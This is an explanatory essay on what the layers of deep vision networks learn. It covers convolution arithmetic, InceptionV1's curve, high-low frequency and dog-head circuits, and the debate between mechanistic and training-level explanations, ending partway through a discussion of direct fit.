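# Mechanistic and end-to-end explanations of what each layer of a deep vision network learns

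## How a vision network is trained and why its middle layers have no assigned meaning

A deep vision network takes in an image and outputs an answer about it, usually the name of the object shown. It has a stack of layers, sometimes a hundred or more, each doing simple arithmetic on the numbers produced by the layer before it. A training procedure sets the weights that control this arithmetic, adjusting all of them together using only the error in the final answer. Researchers call this end-to-end training. It works very well, but engineers specify only what the last layer should output, not what the middle layers should represent. In *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, a survey of attempts to find out what those layers represent, Zhang and Zhu (2018) attribute the network's black-box nature to end-to-end training.

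Researchers have responded in roughly three ways. Some try to identify the parts of the trained network and what each one does. Others think the network's architecture, data and training objective explain it better. A third group prefers to build vision models from steps whose function they already know. All three take the same few mechanics for granted.

### From pixels to receptive fields

An image enters the network as an array of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network combines these numbers locally. It places a small grid of weights, called a filter, over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation.

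Take a single-colour patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, and a 3×3 filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right:

```
patch                          filter
20   20   20   200   200       -1   0   1
20   20   20   200   200       -1   0   1
20   20   20   200   200       -1   0   1
```

The sum over the first three columns is 3 × (20 − 20) = 0. One and two steps to the right, it is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. The filter gives 0 where brightness is uniform and a large number at a vertical edge. It gives −540 at the edge in the mirror image of the patch, which is bright on the left and dark on the right.

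The next operation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design*, write the two steps as y = a·x + b and z = max(0, y), where x is the patch, a the filter's weights and b a constant called the bias. The result z is the activation at that position. They also explain that without the ReLU, the next layer could fail to distinguish a pattern from its negative. A response of −540 passed on through a negative weight would have the same effect on that layer as +540 passed on through a positive one. With the ReLU, a network needs separate filters for the two edges. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, found that the edge filters in the first layer of that trained network almost always come in pairs with opposite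 signs.

A layer has many filters, and each produces its own grid of activations, called a channel. Researchers call a channel and its filter together a unit or neuron. The same unit runs at every position, so a single image yields hundreds of activations per unit, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) points out. A filter in a later layer normally spans all the channels of the previous layer, so a unit can combine, for example, edges of several orientations into a corner. Between some layers, the network applies pooling, which shrinks the grid. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, which discards some information about a pattern's exact position.

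The part of the image that can affect a unit at one position is its receptive field. In a stack of three 3×3 layers, a unit in the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels. A unit in the second depends on 3×3 positions in the first, and the outermost of these reach one pixel further on each side, so it depends on 5×5 pixels. A unit in the third depends on 7×7. In general, a filter k positions wide adds (k − 1) × s pixels to the width, where s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions of the grid it works on. Pooling typically doubles s, so receptive fields grow faster with depth. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, credits the 2014 VGG work with the idea that a series of 3×3 filters can replace a 5×5 or 7×7 one. These calculated sizes are upper limits. According to Zhang and Zhu, Zhou and co-workers measured the region that actually affects a unit's output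 and found it smaller than the filter sizes imply.

### What the training corrects

Researchers in this area usually train image classifiers on the ImageNet challenge, which supplies about 1.2 million training images, each with one correct label out of 1,000, and another 50,000 images for validation. Some of the labels are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 error, which the challenge used for its rankings, is the share for which the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring.

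In each training step, an image passes through the network, which produces 1,000 scores, and a formula called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how bad the answer was. It is usually −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, and calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process over the whole training set many times.

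The loss has no term for the middle layers. Training changes a weight in layer five because the change improves the final output, and any other middle layers that produced the same outputs would have the same loss. Such alternatives are easy to construct. In a plain network, a layer of 64 ReLU units can be reordered in more than 10^89 ways, and the network computes the same function as long as each unit keeps its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights. Doubling one unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its activations but leaves the network's output unchanged.

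These alternatives are trivial, since the layer still holds the same information. It matters more that training also leaves open which information the layer holds. Zhang and Zhu describe a network trained to recognise attributes of faces, including whether the person wore lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score hardly changed. The network had learned to use other parts of the face that tended to go along with lipstick in the training images, and its answers didn't reveal this as long as those cues still accompanied lipstick.

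The architecture and the later layers limit what the middle layers can learn. A unit with a receptive field of seven pixels can't detect a dog's head, whatever the loss function. In *An Overview of Early Vision*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reason that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment just described, only creates features that help the features after them. How much these constraints limit the middle layers is a question for experiment.

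### The older pipeline and AlexNet

Before 2012, the middle stages of most vision systems had an assigned meaning because people had designed them. A typical system began by computing local descriptors, which summarise small patches of the image. The best-known, SIFT, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. A second step matched the descriptors against a dictionary of typical ones and pooled the results over the image into one long list of numbers. Only the last step, a separate classifier that learned to sort these lists into categories, needed labels.

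In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, Mallat (2016) writes that descriptors of this kind dominated image classification until 2010, and explains their limits mathematically. They average over position, which makes them stable when an object shifts or deforms a little but also destroys information. To limit the loss, designers kept the patches small, around 16 pixels on a side, so the descriptors missed large-scale structure.

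In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet challenge with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained end to end. Its top-5 error was 15.3% (16.4% without extra ImageNet training images), against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed descriptors. By 2014 the top entries were all convolutional networks, and the winning error had fallen to 6.67%. Accuracy had improved greatly, but researchers no longer specified what each stage was for.

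### The layout of InceptionV1

The 2014 winner was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, and researchers later did most of the early work on circuits with it. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it mainly from a repeated block called the Inception module. Each module applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling branch side by side, then stacks the resulting channels. The first module has 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 output channels. To save computation, narrow 1×1 layers reduce the number of channels going into the larger filters.

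Interpretability researchers use their own names for the layers. The last column of the table gives the largest possible receptive field, calculated from the filter sizes and spacings along the 5×5 branch of every module.

| Layer | Operation | Grid | Units | Receptive field (pixels wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution | 112×112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56×56 | 64 | 11 |
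| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | Inception module | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | Inception module | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | Inception module | 14×14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | Inception module | 14×14 | 512 | 235 |
| mixed4c | Inception module | 14×14 | 512 | 299 |
| mixed4d | Inception module | 14×14 | 528 | 363 |
| mixed4e | Inception module | 14×14 | 832 | 427 |
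| mixed5a | Inception module | 7×7 | 832 | 587 |
| mixed5b | Inception module | 7×7 | 1024 | 715 |

Authors often shorten "mixed4e" to "4e" and write 4e:55 for unit 55 of that layer. The first five layers, which they call early vision, have 1,056 units in total. From mixed4b on, the receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel image. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over the grid, and a final layer of weights turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 scores. The network has roughly 6.8 million weights. One such network applied to one crop of each image had a top-5 error of 10.07%, and Szegedy and colleagues reduced this to 6.67% by averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each image.

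InceptionV1 is a slight exception to the rule that training corrects only the output. Szegedy and colleagues worried that the signal from backpropagation would be too weak when it reached the early layers, so they attached two small extra classifiers, at mixed4a and mixed4d. They added the classifiers' losses to the total with a weight of 0.3 and discarded the classifiers after training. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, a catalogue of the network's units, still lists three softmax outputs. The extra losses put some direct pressure on the middle of the network to separate the classes. But the extra classifiers predict the same 1,000 labels as the main one, and they don't specify what any individual unit should detect.

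Two later designs come up often. A residual network adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction and backpropagation has a short route to the early layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention, a weighting it computes separately for each image, so information can pass between distant patches from the first layer on. Both designs are in use in 2026, as are convolutional networks in general, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) treats all of them as modern architectures. InceptionV1 is now used mostly as a subject of research.

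### Three positions

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a network's behaviour by what its internal parts do and how they connect. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known statement of this programme, and it makes three claims that it calls speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that a unit or combination of units responds to. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the third claim is true, training repeatedly produces much the same middle layers, even though the loss would allow many others. Olah and colleagues base their confidence on thousands of hours spent studying single units. They also admit that some units respond to several unrelated things, and suspect that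 the cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that mechanistic explanations of trained networks will get very far. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every one of them, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They argue that the weights store facts about the world, which is full of peculiarities that no short description captures. They therefore prefer a training-level explanation, based on the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. They allow that somebody may one day find a compact language for what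 goes on inside, so their disagreement with supporters of mechanistic explanation is at least partly about the empirical question of whether a readable description exists.

The remaining position is to avoid the problem by building a staged model, in which each successive step has its own function or training target. Its supporters propose quite different models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models, staged or not, whose form is constrained enough for people to follow them, above all in courts and hospitals, and argues that they need not be less accurate. Kuo and colleagues keep the shape of a convolutional network but calculate each layer's weights from the statistics of the previous layer's output, in one pass and without backpropagation. ReduNet, a more recent design, also derives each layer from the one before,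 but it tends to need a large number of layers. *Lightweight Adaptive ReduNet via Hyperspherical Manifold Learning* (2026) aims to reduce that number. Buchanan and colleagues go further and interpret each layer of an ordinary network as one step of a procedure that compresses the data. If they are right, the theory behind staged models also partly explains networks that weren't built in stages.

### Two meanings of "end-to-end explanation"

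People use "end-to-end explanation" to mean two different things. One is the training-level explanation that Lillicrap and Kording favour, which accounts for an end-to-end trained network by describing the process that produced it. The other is the output of an explainer, a second model trained end to end to answer questions about the first one's internal activity, such as what unit 4e:55 responds to.

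A training-level explanation can be entirely correct without explaining why the network classified a particular photograph as a husky. A trained explainer will produce an answer for any photograph, but that answer may not be faithful, meaning it may not match the computation the network performed. Rudin raises this concern about any second model built to explain a first. If the explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models work the same way. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the available data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions using race, and would then explain them by a factor the original never used. This argument applies most directly to explainers that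 only copy a model's outputs. A trained explainer with access to the activations has more information, but its training also corrects only its final answers, so someone still has to check those answers against the network.

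## The case for reading features and circuits out of the trained network

Supporters of mechanistic explanation think the best way to find out what a network's layers do is to examine its weights and activations directly. All of them can be inspected, and supporters believe that patient study will reveal an order people can understand. Much of the work on vision networks came from a group around Chris Olah, then at OpenAI. From 2020, the group published its findings in a series of articles called Circuits, most of them about InceptionV1.

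### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains a phenomenon. In the heart, the entities include chambers and valves, the activities include contracting and opening, and the organisation is their arrangement and timing. Together these explain why blood flows in one direction, which neither a list of the parts nor a record of the blood always flowing that way would explain. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that research on neural networks is "mechanistic" in the same sense. In a network, the entities are units or groups of units, the activities are multiplications, sums and ReLUs, and the weights supply the organisation.

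In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza applies to neural networks three standard strategies that biologists use to find mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a task into smaller tasks, or a system into parts. Localisation identifies which part performs which task. Recomposition builds a model from the supposed parts to see whether it behaves like the original. The research on curves described below uses all three.

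Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the main reason for reading features and circuits out of a trained network, which is that its functional organisation emerges during training and has to be discovered. The usual explanation tools give narrower information, such as which pixels mattered most for one output. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When an apple has a label with the name of another object stuck on it, CLIP may classify the apple as that object. Highlighting the label would show that it affected the output, but not why a written word could outweigh the apple's appearance. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake understandable and lets people predict similar ones. These units may not be the whole explanation,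 because better-worded candidate captions make the mistake much rarer.

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares a trained network to a computer program whose variable names are all missing. To reverse engineer the network, researchers first have to understand its units, which correspond to the variables, and then the weights that connect them. This explains why people had long looked at first-layer weights and hardly any others. A first-layer weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of a pixel, so its role is clear. A fifth-layer weight multiplies the activation of a fourth-layer unit, and nobody can interpret it without knowing what that unit responds to.

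Rabiza argues that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the physical details. This responds to philosophers who might object that a network isn't a genuine mechanism because it is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. The response seems adequate here, because explaining what a layer learns doesn't require knowing which transistor detects a curve. Williams and colleagues make the more consequential point that a biological system has mechanisms at several levels, from molecules to organs, and no single level is the correct one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene. On that view, units, combinations of units and larger groups could all be legitimate parts.

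### Three claims, stated strongly

Olah and colleagues are stricter about which parts to choose in *Zoom In*. The first of their three claims is that features are the *fundamental* unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, such as 0.8 times one unit's activation plus 0.6 times another's. The simplest direction is a single unit, and most of their examples are single units, but the definition also allows features that no unit represents by itself. The circuits in their second claim often have fewer than a dozen features.

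Olah and colleagues chose to state these claims strongly even though they might be wrong. They compare their claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly mistaken. Olah and colleagues' own third claim, that features and circuits are universal across networks, is the one their approach needs least. If it is false, researchers can still understand the circuits of one network, but they will have to start again with the next. If it is true in its strongest form, they could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every model.

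The first claim was already controversial when *Zoom In* appeared. Some researchers had argued that networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns people can't see, and that supposed object detectors had been misunderstood. It is hard to separate a feature from whatever usually accompanies it. Olah's example is unit 4b:409, which fires for photographs of dogs' heads. It could be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for the kind of fur found only on heads. An image synthesised to excite the unit contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which supports the idea that the unit detects whole heads.

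### The first five layers, in order

The group looked at every unit in the first five layers of InceptionV1 and sorted them into families of units that respond to variants of the same thing, such as the same pattern at different angles.

Most units in InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, are either Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, or colour-contrast units, which respond where one colour meets another. These two families dominate the first layer of every vision model the group examined. They are messier than usual in InceptionV1, perhaps because the error signal reached the first layer only weakly during training.

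The second layer, conv2d1, contains "complex Gabor" units, which respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker. The edge example from the previous section shows how this can work. One filter gives 540 at a dark-to-bright edge, and the filter with the opposite signs gives 540 at a bright-to-dark edge. A later unit with a weight of +1 on both receives 540 + 0 in the first case and 0 + 540 in the second, so it responds equally to both edges. The group uses the term "union over cases" for this pattern, in which the network detects two variants separately and then adds them. Complex Gabors also combine several filters of similar orientation, which makes them less sensitive to the edge's exact position. Other units in this layer respond to colour contrast or to coarse, slowly varying patterns.

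Simple shapes appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its units are line detectors, which prefer one long line to the repeated stripes of a Gabor pattern. The layer also has detectors for tiny curves and corners, one detector for a very small circle, and many texture and colour units. The shape detectors still fire moderately when only part of their shape is present.

In mixed3a the variety increases. There are curve detectors, triangle detectors and small-circle detectors that also serve to find eyes. One family responds to the absence of colour, and its circuit is especially simple because nearly all of its large weights are negative. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the activations of colour units in the previous layer, a black-and-white detector computes roughly

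```
z = max(0, b − w1·c1 − w2·c2 − …)
```

If b and the w's are positive, z is above zero only when the colour units are nearly inactive. Another 15 units, 6% of the layer, are high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other.

The last of the five layers, mixed3b, includes detectors for the boundaries of objects, which combine cues such as edges, changes of colour and the output of the previous layer's high-low frequency detectors. Other units assemble curves into circles, spirals and S-shapes, and some respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, presumably because ImageNet contains so many dogs. There are also crude detectors for small heads. But the group found many mixed3b units hard to describe. Some seemed to be partial detectors for an animal's body part that also responded to many other things.

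### Evidence that the curve detectors detect curves

The group studied curve detectors far more closely than any other family of units. Ten units in mixed3b, 2% of the layer, respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. ImageNet has no label for curves, so the network was not directly trained to detect them. Curve detectors are also a useful test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everybody accepts, and the more disputed detectors for ears or faces.

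The researchers synthesised images to excite these units, a method with its own difficulties, and got curves every time, even when they also optimised for variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so they take this as evidence that curves cause the units to fire.

Photographs are harder to interpret. Unit 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases, and many of the images that excite it most are clocks, so the top images alone can't show whether it detects curves or clocks. Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, therefore labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images or curves facing the wrong way. Strong activations corresponded closely to curves. Weak activations are far more common, and many of the images that produced them seemed to contain no curve.

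To allow for this, the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. That is a modest share for a supposedly pure curve detector. The group thinks labelling errors explain part of the rest. When they traced which earlier units had contributed, they found faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had not labelled as curves. But this check relied on the interpretation that the labelling was meant to test.

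Computer-drawn images gave clearer results because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some drawn curves produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference, and the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They responded less to sharp angles than to curves, and their response grew as the researchers rounded an angle off. Straight edges produced a partial response, which makes sense if a straight edge counts as a very gentle curve. But the units did not respond reliably to every curve. Some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

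In another experiment, the researchers gradually rotated photographs that excited one unit. As its activation faded, the unit for the next orientation began to fire. The ten units together cover most orientations, and units that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill the gaps. Other researchers later found more curve detectors for the gaps by breaking the activations down into features that individual units don't show.

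Olah and colleagues concede that none of this rules out the units also responding to some rare second stimulus. They add three arguments based on the weights: how the network builds the detectors, which later units use them, and whether a person can build working copies. The later units that use them are mostly detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect if the earlier units detect curves.

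### Building a curve from line segments

A simplified example shows how weights can do this. Suppose the previous layer has detectors for vertical, diagonal and horizontal line segments, each with an activation of 1 where its segment is present and 0 elsewhere. A unit for the upper-left part of a circle could have these weights:

```
place in the patch    segment           weight
lower left            vertical    |     +1
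upper left            diagonal    /     +1
upper right           horizontal  —     +1
bias                                    −2
```

The arc contains all three segments in the right places, so the unit's activation is 3 − 2 = 1. A right-angled corner has the vertical and horizontal segments but no diagonal, which gives 2 − 2 = 0. A straight vertical line matches in only one place, and the ReLU turns 1 − 2 = −1 into 0.

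InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over five layers. Gabor filters in conv2d0 feed rough line detectors in conv2d1, which feed detectors for lines and tiny curves in conv2d2. Mixed3a combines these into early curve detectors, and mixed3b combines early curves and lines into the ten full curve detectors.

The last of these steps is the easiest to see in the weights. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one. When the two prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. An early curve at any point on the arc raises the full detector's activation, as the line segments did in the example. When the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the opposite way lowers the activation. If the orientations are close but not identical, the weights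 are often larger at the end of the arc where the two curves align better.

This picture is approximate. InceptionV1 passes the signals through a narrow 1×1 layer before the 5×5 filters, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them.

The same pattern recurs for every orientation, with the weights rotated to match. The group calls this equivariance, and it greatly reduces how much there is to explain, because someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine. A few sentences can describe the plan of the whole circuit, even though it has about 50,000 weights (less than 1% of the network).

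Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their reading of InceptionV1's curve circuit by rebuilding it. They wrote a small Python program to set the weights of a blank network, with hundreds of units across five layers, following the plan they had read out of InceptionV1. They didn't train this network or copy the original weights. When they showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial detectors responded approximately as the original ones did. The artificial detectors handled colours and textures less well, so the plan leaves out part of what training had produced.

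Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that the group's hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. I am a little more cautious, because any good curve detector should respond to drawn curves in a similar way, whatever method it uses.

The comparison shows that the plan is good enough to detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 follows the same plan comes mainly from its own weights. The comparison also didn't measure how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the hand-written detectors replaced its own.

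### Two circuits that are harder to guess

High-low frequency detectors were a surprise, unlike curve detectors, which an engineer might well have predicted and which resemble cells biologists had already found in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that the photographs that excite them often show a sharp, detailed object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers. The detectors also fire for text in a watermark and for brushed metal next to a shiny screen, so they don't respond only to the boundaries of objects.

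The network could build these units by combining earlier units that already have a direction, or by arranging units without one in space. The researchers examined the weights and found the second. Most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures, and the same two groups feed all the detectors. A detector for detail on the left has positive weights from the fine-texture group on the left and negative ones on the right. The signs are reversed for the coarse-texture group.

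The researchers tested whether the groups were real with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few recurring patterns. It recovered one fine-texture and one coarse-texture pattern. When the researchers showed the network artificial textures, the two patterns responded to how fine the texture was and were mostly unaffected by its angle. InceptionV1's narrow 1×1 layer may have made the separation unusually clean, but the researchers found similar patterns in networks without such a layer.

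Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest connections from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries, often regardless of which side has the detail. This gives the detectors an understandable purpose, since a change from sharp to blurred is often a sign of a boundary between objects.

The second circuit lies deeper and spans four layers. ImageNet includes around a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways among them, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways have negative weights to one another, and at the end some units take positive inputs from both. If l and r stand for the evidence for each direction, an idealised version is

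```
left   = max(0, l − r)
right  = max(0, r − l)
head   = left + right
```

The formula gives a high value for a clear head facing either way and zero for a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both directions equally well. Olah and colleagues had thought the network might respond to such a jumble, and were somewhat surprised that training had found a more orderly solution. The positions of the weights also fit this reading. For example, units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. The real circuit is more complicated than the formula, because eyes, fur and other parts also influence the final units by routes that bypass both pathways.

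### Whether other networks learn the same things

The group found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They also saw some of these low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes rather than objects. In the networks compared in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the high-low units appear at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

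Similar features also tend to group together when engineers divide a layer into parallel branches. In the first layer of AlexNet, black-and-white Gabor filters formed on one branch and coarse colour detectors on the other, although the designers did not assign them there. *Branch Specialization* reports the same kind of grouping in later layers and in a wide range of models.

Olah and colleagues call their own evidence for universality anecdotal. They point out that two units in different networks can have highly correlated activations but detect different things, such as fur and dogs. A convincing demonstration would identify the same features in several layers of many networks and then show that similar weights connect them. The work on high-low frequency detectors comes closest, because the researchers compared both the detectors and the circuits that produce them in three other networks.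 It is much less certain that the finding extends to features in deep layers.

Kästner and Crook cite a theoretical argument by Cao and Yamins for expecting some convergence. Cao and Yamins argue that there are fewer ways to perform a difficult task efficiently, so systems that do so tend to end up with similar internal functions. If they are right, the task and the architecture explain a good deal about the circuits, and supporters of training-level explanation can also use this point.

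### Predictions and objections

Olah and colleagues regard claims about circuits as claims that experiments can refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. For a very small circuit, the prediction may require only arithmetic. Claims about a whole network, such as "it recognises objects by their shape", are much harder to state precisely or to test. But each claim about a circuit covers very little of the network's behaviour.

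For example, if a unit in the dog-head circuit really detects heads and necks facing right, removing it should mainly harm the recognition of animals facing right. Olah reports that when the group removed this unit, the network misclassified such animals. This is stronger evidence than another set of matching photographs because it shows that the unit affects the network's answers. A fuller test would also check that recognition of animals facing left is largely unaffected, since removing almost any important unit could cause some errors.

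One objection is that the group chose its best examples, and that curves, dogs' heads and a few other striking circuits may be exceptions in an otherwise unreadable network. The group replies that it didn't look only at promising units. Its survey of early vision covers every unit, including those it couldn't explain, and readers can click on any unit to see its 50 strongest connections to the layers before and after. This systematic search turned up high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had been looking for.

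Olah also reported that by 2020 the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with around 80% coverage of early vision. If that means 80% of the 1,056 early units, about 2,150 of the understood units lie in deeper layers, which is less than half of the units there. These figures are fairly good evidence against cherry-picking in the first five layers, but not in the rest. They also depend on the group's own judgement of what it understood. The group studied some units for months and others for a few minutes, and it says that some of its families are little more than convenient categories. The deeper layers also contain more units that respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to extrapolate from the early layers.

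*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a paper by vision scientists, challenges the usual account of circuits, which it calls "composition-by-parts": line segments make a curve, curves make an eye, and eyes, ears and legs make a rabbit. The paper stresses inhibition, the negative weights that suppress a unit when certain other features are present. This is a fair criticism of the short summaries, but less so of the detailed studies, which do describe inhibition. The black-and-white detectors depend almost entirely on negative weights, and both the curve and dog-head circuits need them to exclude the wrong orientation, so a complete reading of a circuit has to include them.

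A more practical problem is that the work is slow. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on its ten units. They reply that a family's basic function is usually apparent at a glance, and that the months went into confirming it and working out the details. Kästner and Crook add that researchers needn't examine every weight separately if the same patterns recur, as they do across the ten curve detectors, and that software may take over some of the search. They also think the effort is easier to justify where a failure would be dangerous, and that regulators could reasonably ask for some mechanistic understanding before a system is used in such settings.

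## The case for explaining the network by its training

Researchers spent months studying ten curve detectors, which are in an early layer and detect a feature that people already have a name for. Supporters of training-level explanation doubt that the same effort would be worthwhile for a whole network. They think the training recipe can be described briefly, unlike the middle layers.

### The argument from compactness

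Lillicrap and Kording argue that people understand a system when they can describe it compactly enough to communicate it to one another, so a printout of a network's weights would not be enough.

They then argue that no such description exists for hard tasks, and compare tic-tac-toe with Go. A player who follows a handful of rules never loses at tic-tac-toe, so a short text could replace a network that had mastered the game. The rules of Go are also short, but nobody has managed to explain in a few pages how to play it well, and recognising objects seems similarly hard to explain.

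Lillicrap and Kording think a trained network can't be compressed nearly enough to give a short description of it. Engineers can often remove many of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but removing 99% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million weights would still leave 68,000 numbers.

The network can instead be explained by the short code that defines and trains it. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that their rules of development and learning may be much easier to understand than the resulting connections.

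The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the training recipe is short. The code is short partly because it refers to the data by name. At 224 pixels a side, the 1.2 million ImageNet training images contain about 180 billion numbers, more than 26,000 times as many as InceptionV1 has weights. If the list of weights is long because the world is full of peculiarities, the recipe contains those peculiarities too, in the dataset. In Lillicrap and Kording's favour, people can understand photographs by looking at them, but not raw weights. Still, nobody could tell from the code and photographs alone that mixed3b would contain ten curve detectors; someone had to train the network and examine it to find them.

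### A microprocessor as a test case

A second argument concerns the methods people use to study such systems. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this processor, and Atari's games console used a nearly identical version. Hobbyists and engineers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 switching transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

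Researchers disabled each transistor in a chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for a game, but a researcher who knew only these results might conclude that some were specialised for Donkey Kong.

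Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. The switching rate of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as the firing rate of a visual neuron might, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that separated fine from coarse textures in the high-low frequency circuit. It reduced the chip's activity to six patterns. Some matched real signals, including the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the patterns revealed little about how the chip processes information.

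Jonas and Kording could judge these results because they knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and activates the parts that carry it out, such as the adder. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The study is a good reason not to name a unit after whatever excites it, or after whatever fails when someone removes it. But it doesn't show that complex systems lack a short mechanistic description, because the processor has one. Jonas and Kording blame the methods. They would have learned more from experiments that isolate a single computation, or from a theory of what to look for, such as knowing that processors contain adders. Research on circuits partly meets these conditions. Researchers studying curve detectors varied one property of a drawing at a time, and they read the weights as well as the activity.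 Their disadvantage is that a trained network may not be organized as a hierarchy of modules, as engineers designed the 6502 to be.

### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, think that people who look for readable rules inside a network have misunderstood how it works. They argue that both artificial networks and brains learn by "direct fit", adjusting a huge number of connections to a huge number of examples. The resulting system can interpolate, or handle new cases that lie among those examples, without needing to discover the rule that generated the examples.

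One demonstration uses a sine wave. A network with three hidden layers of 300 units, about 180,600 weights in all, learned to predict the height of the wave from the horizontal position x. The 10,000 training points all had x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range about as well as the true formula, but its predictions outside the range were useless because it had fitted part of the curve without learning the rule for extending it.

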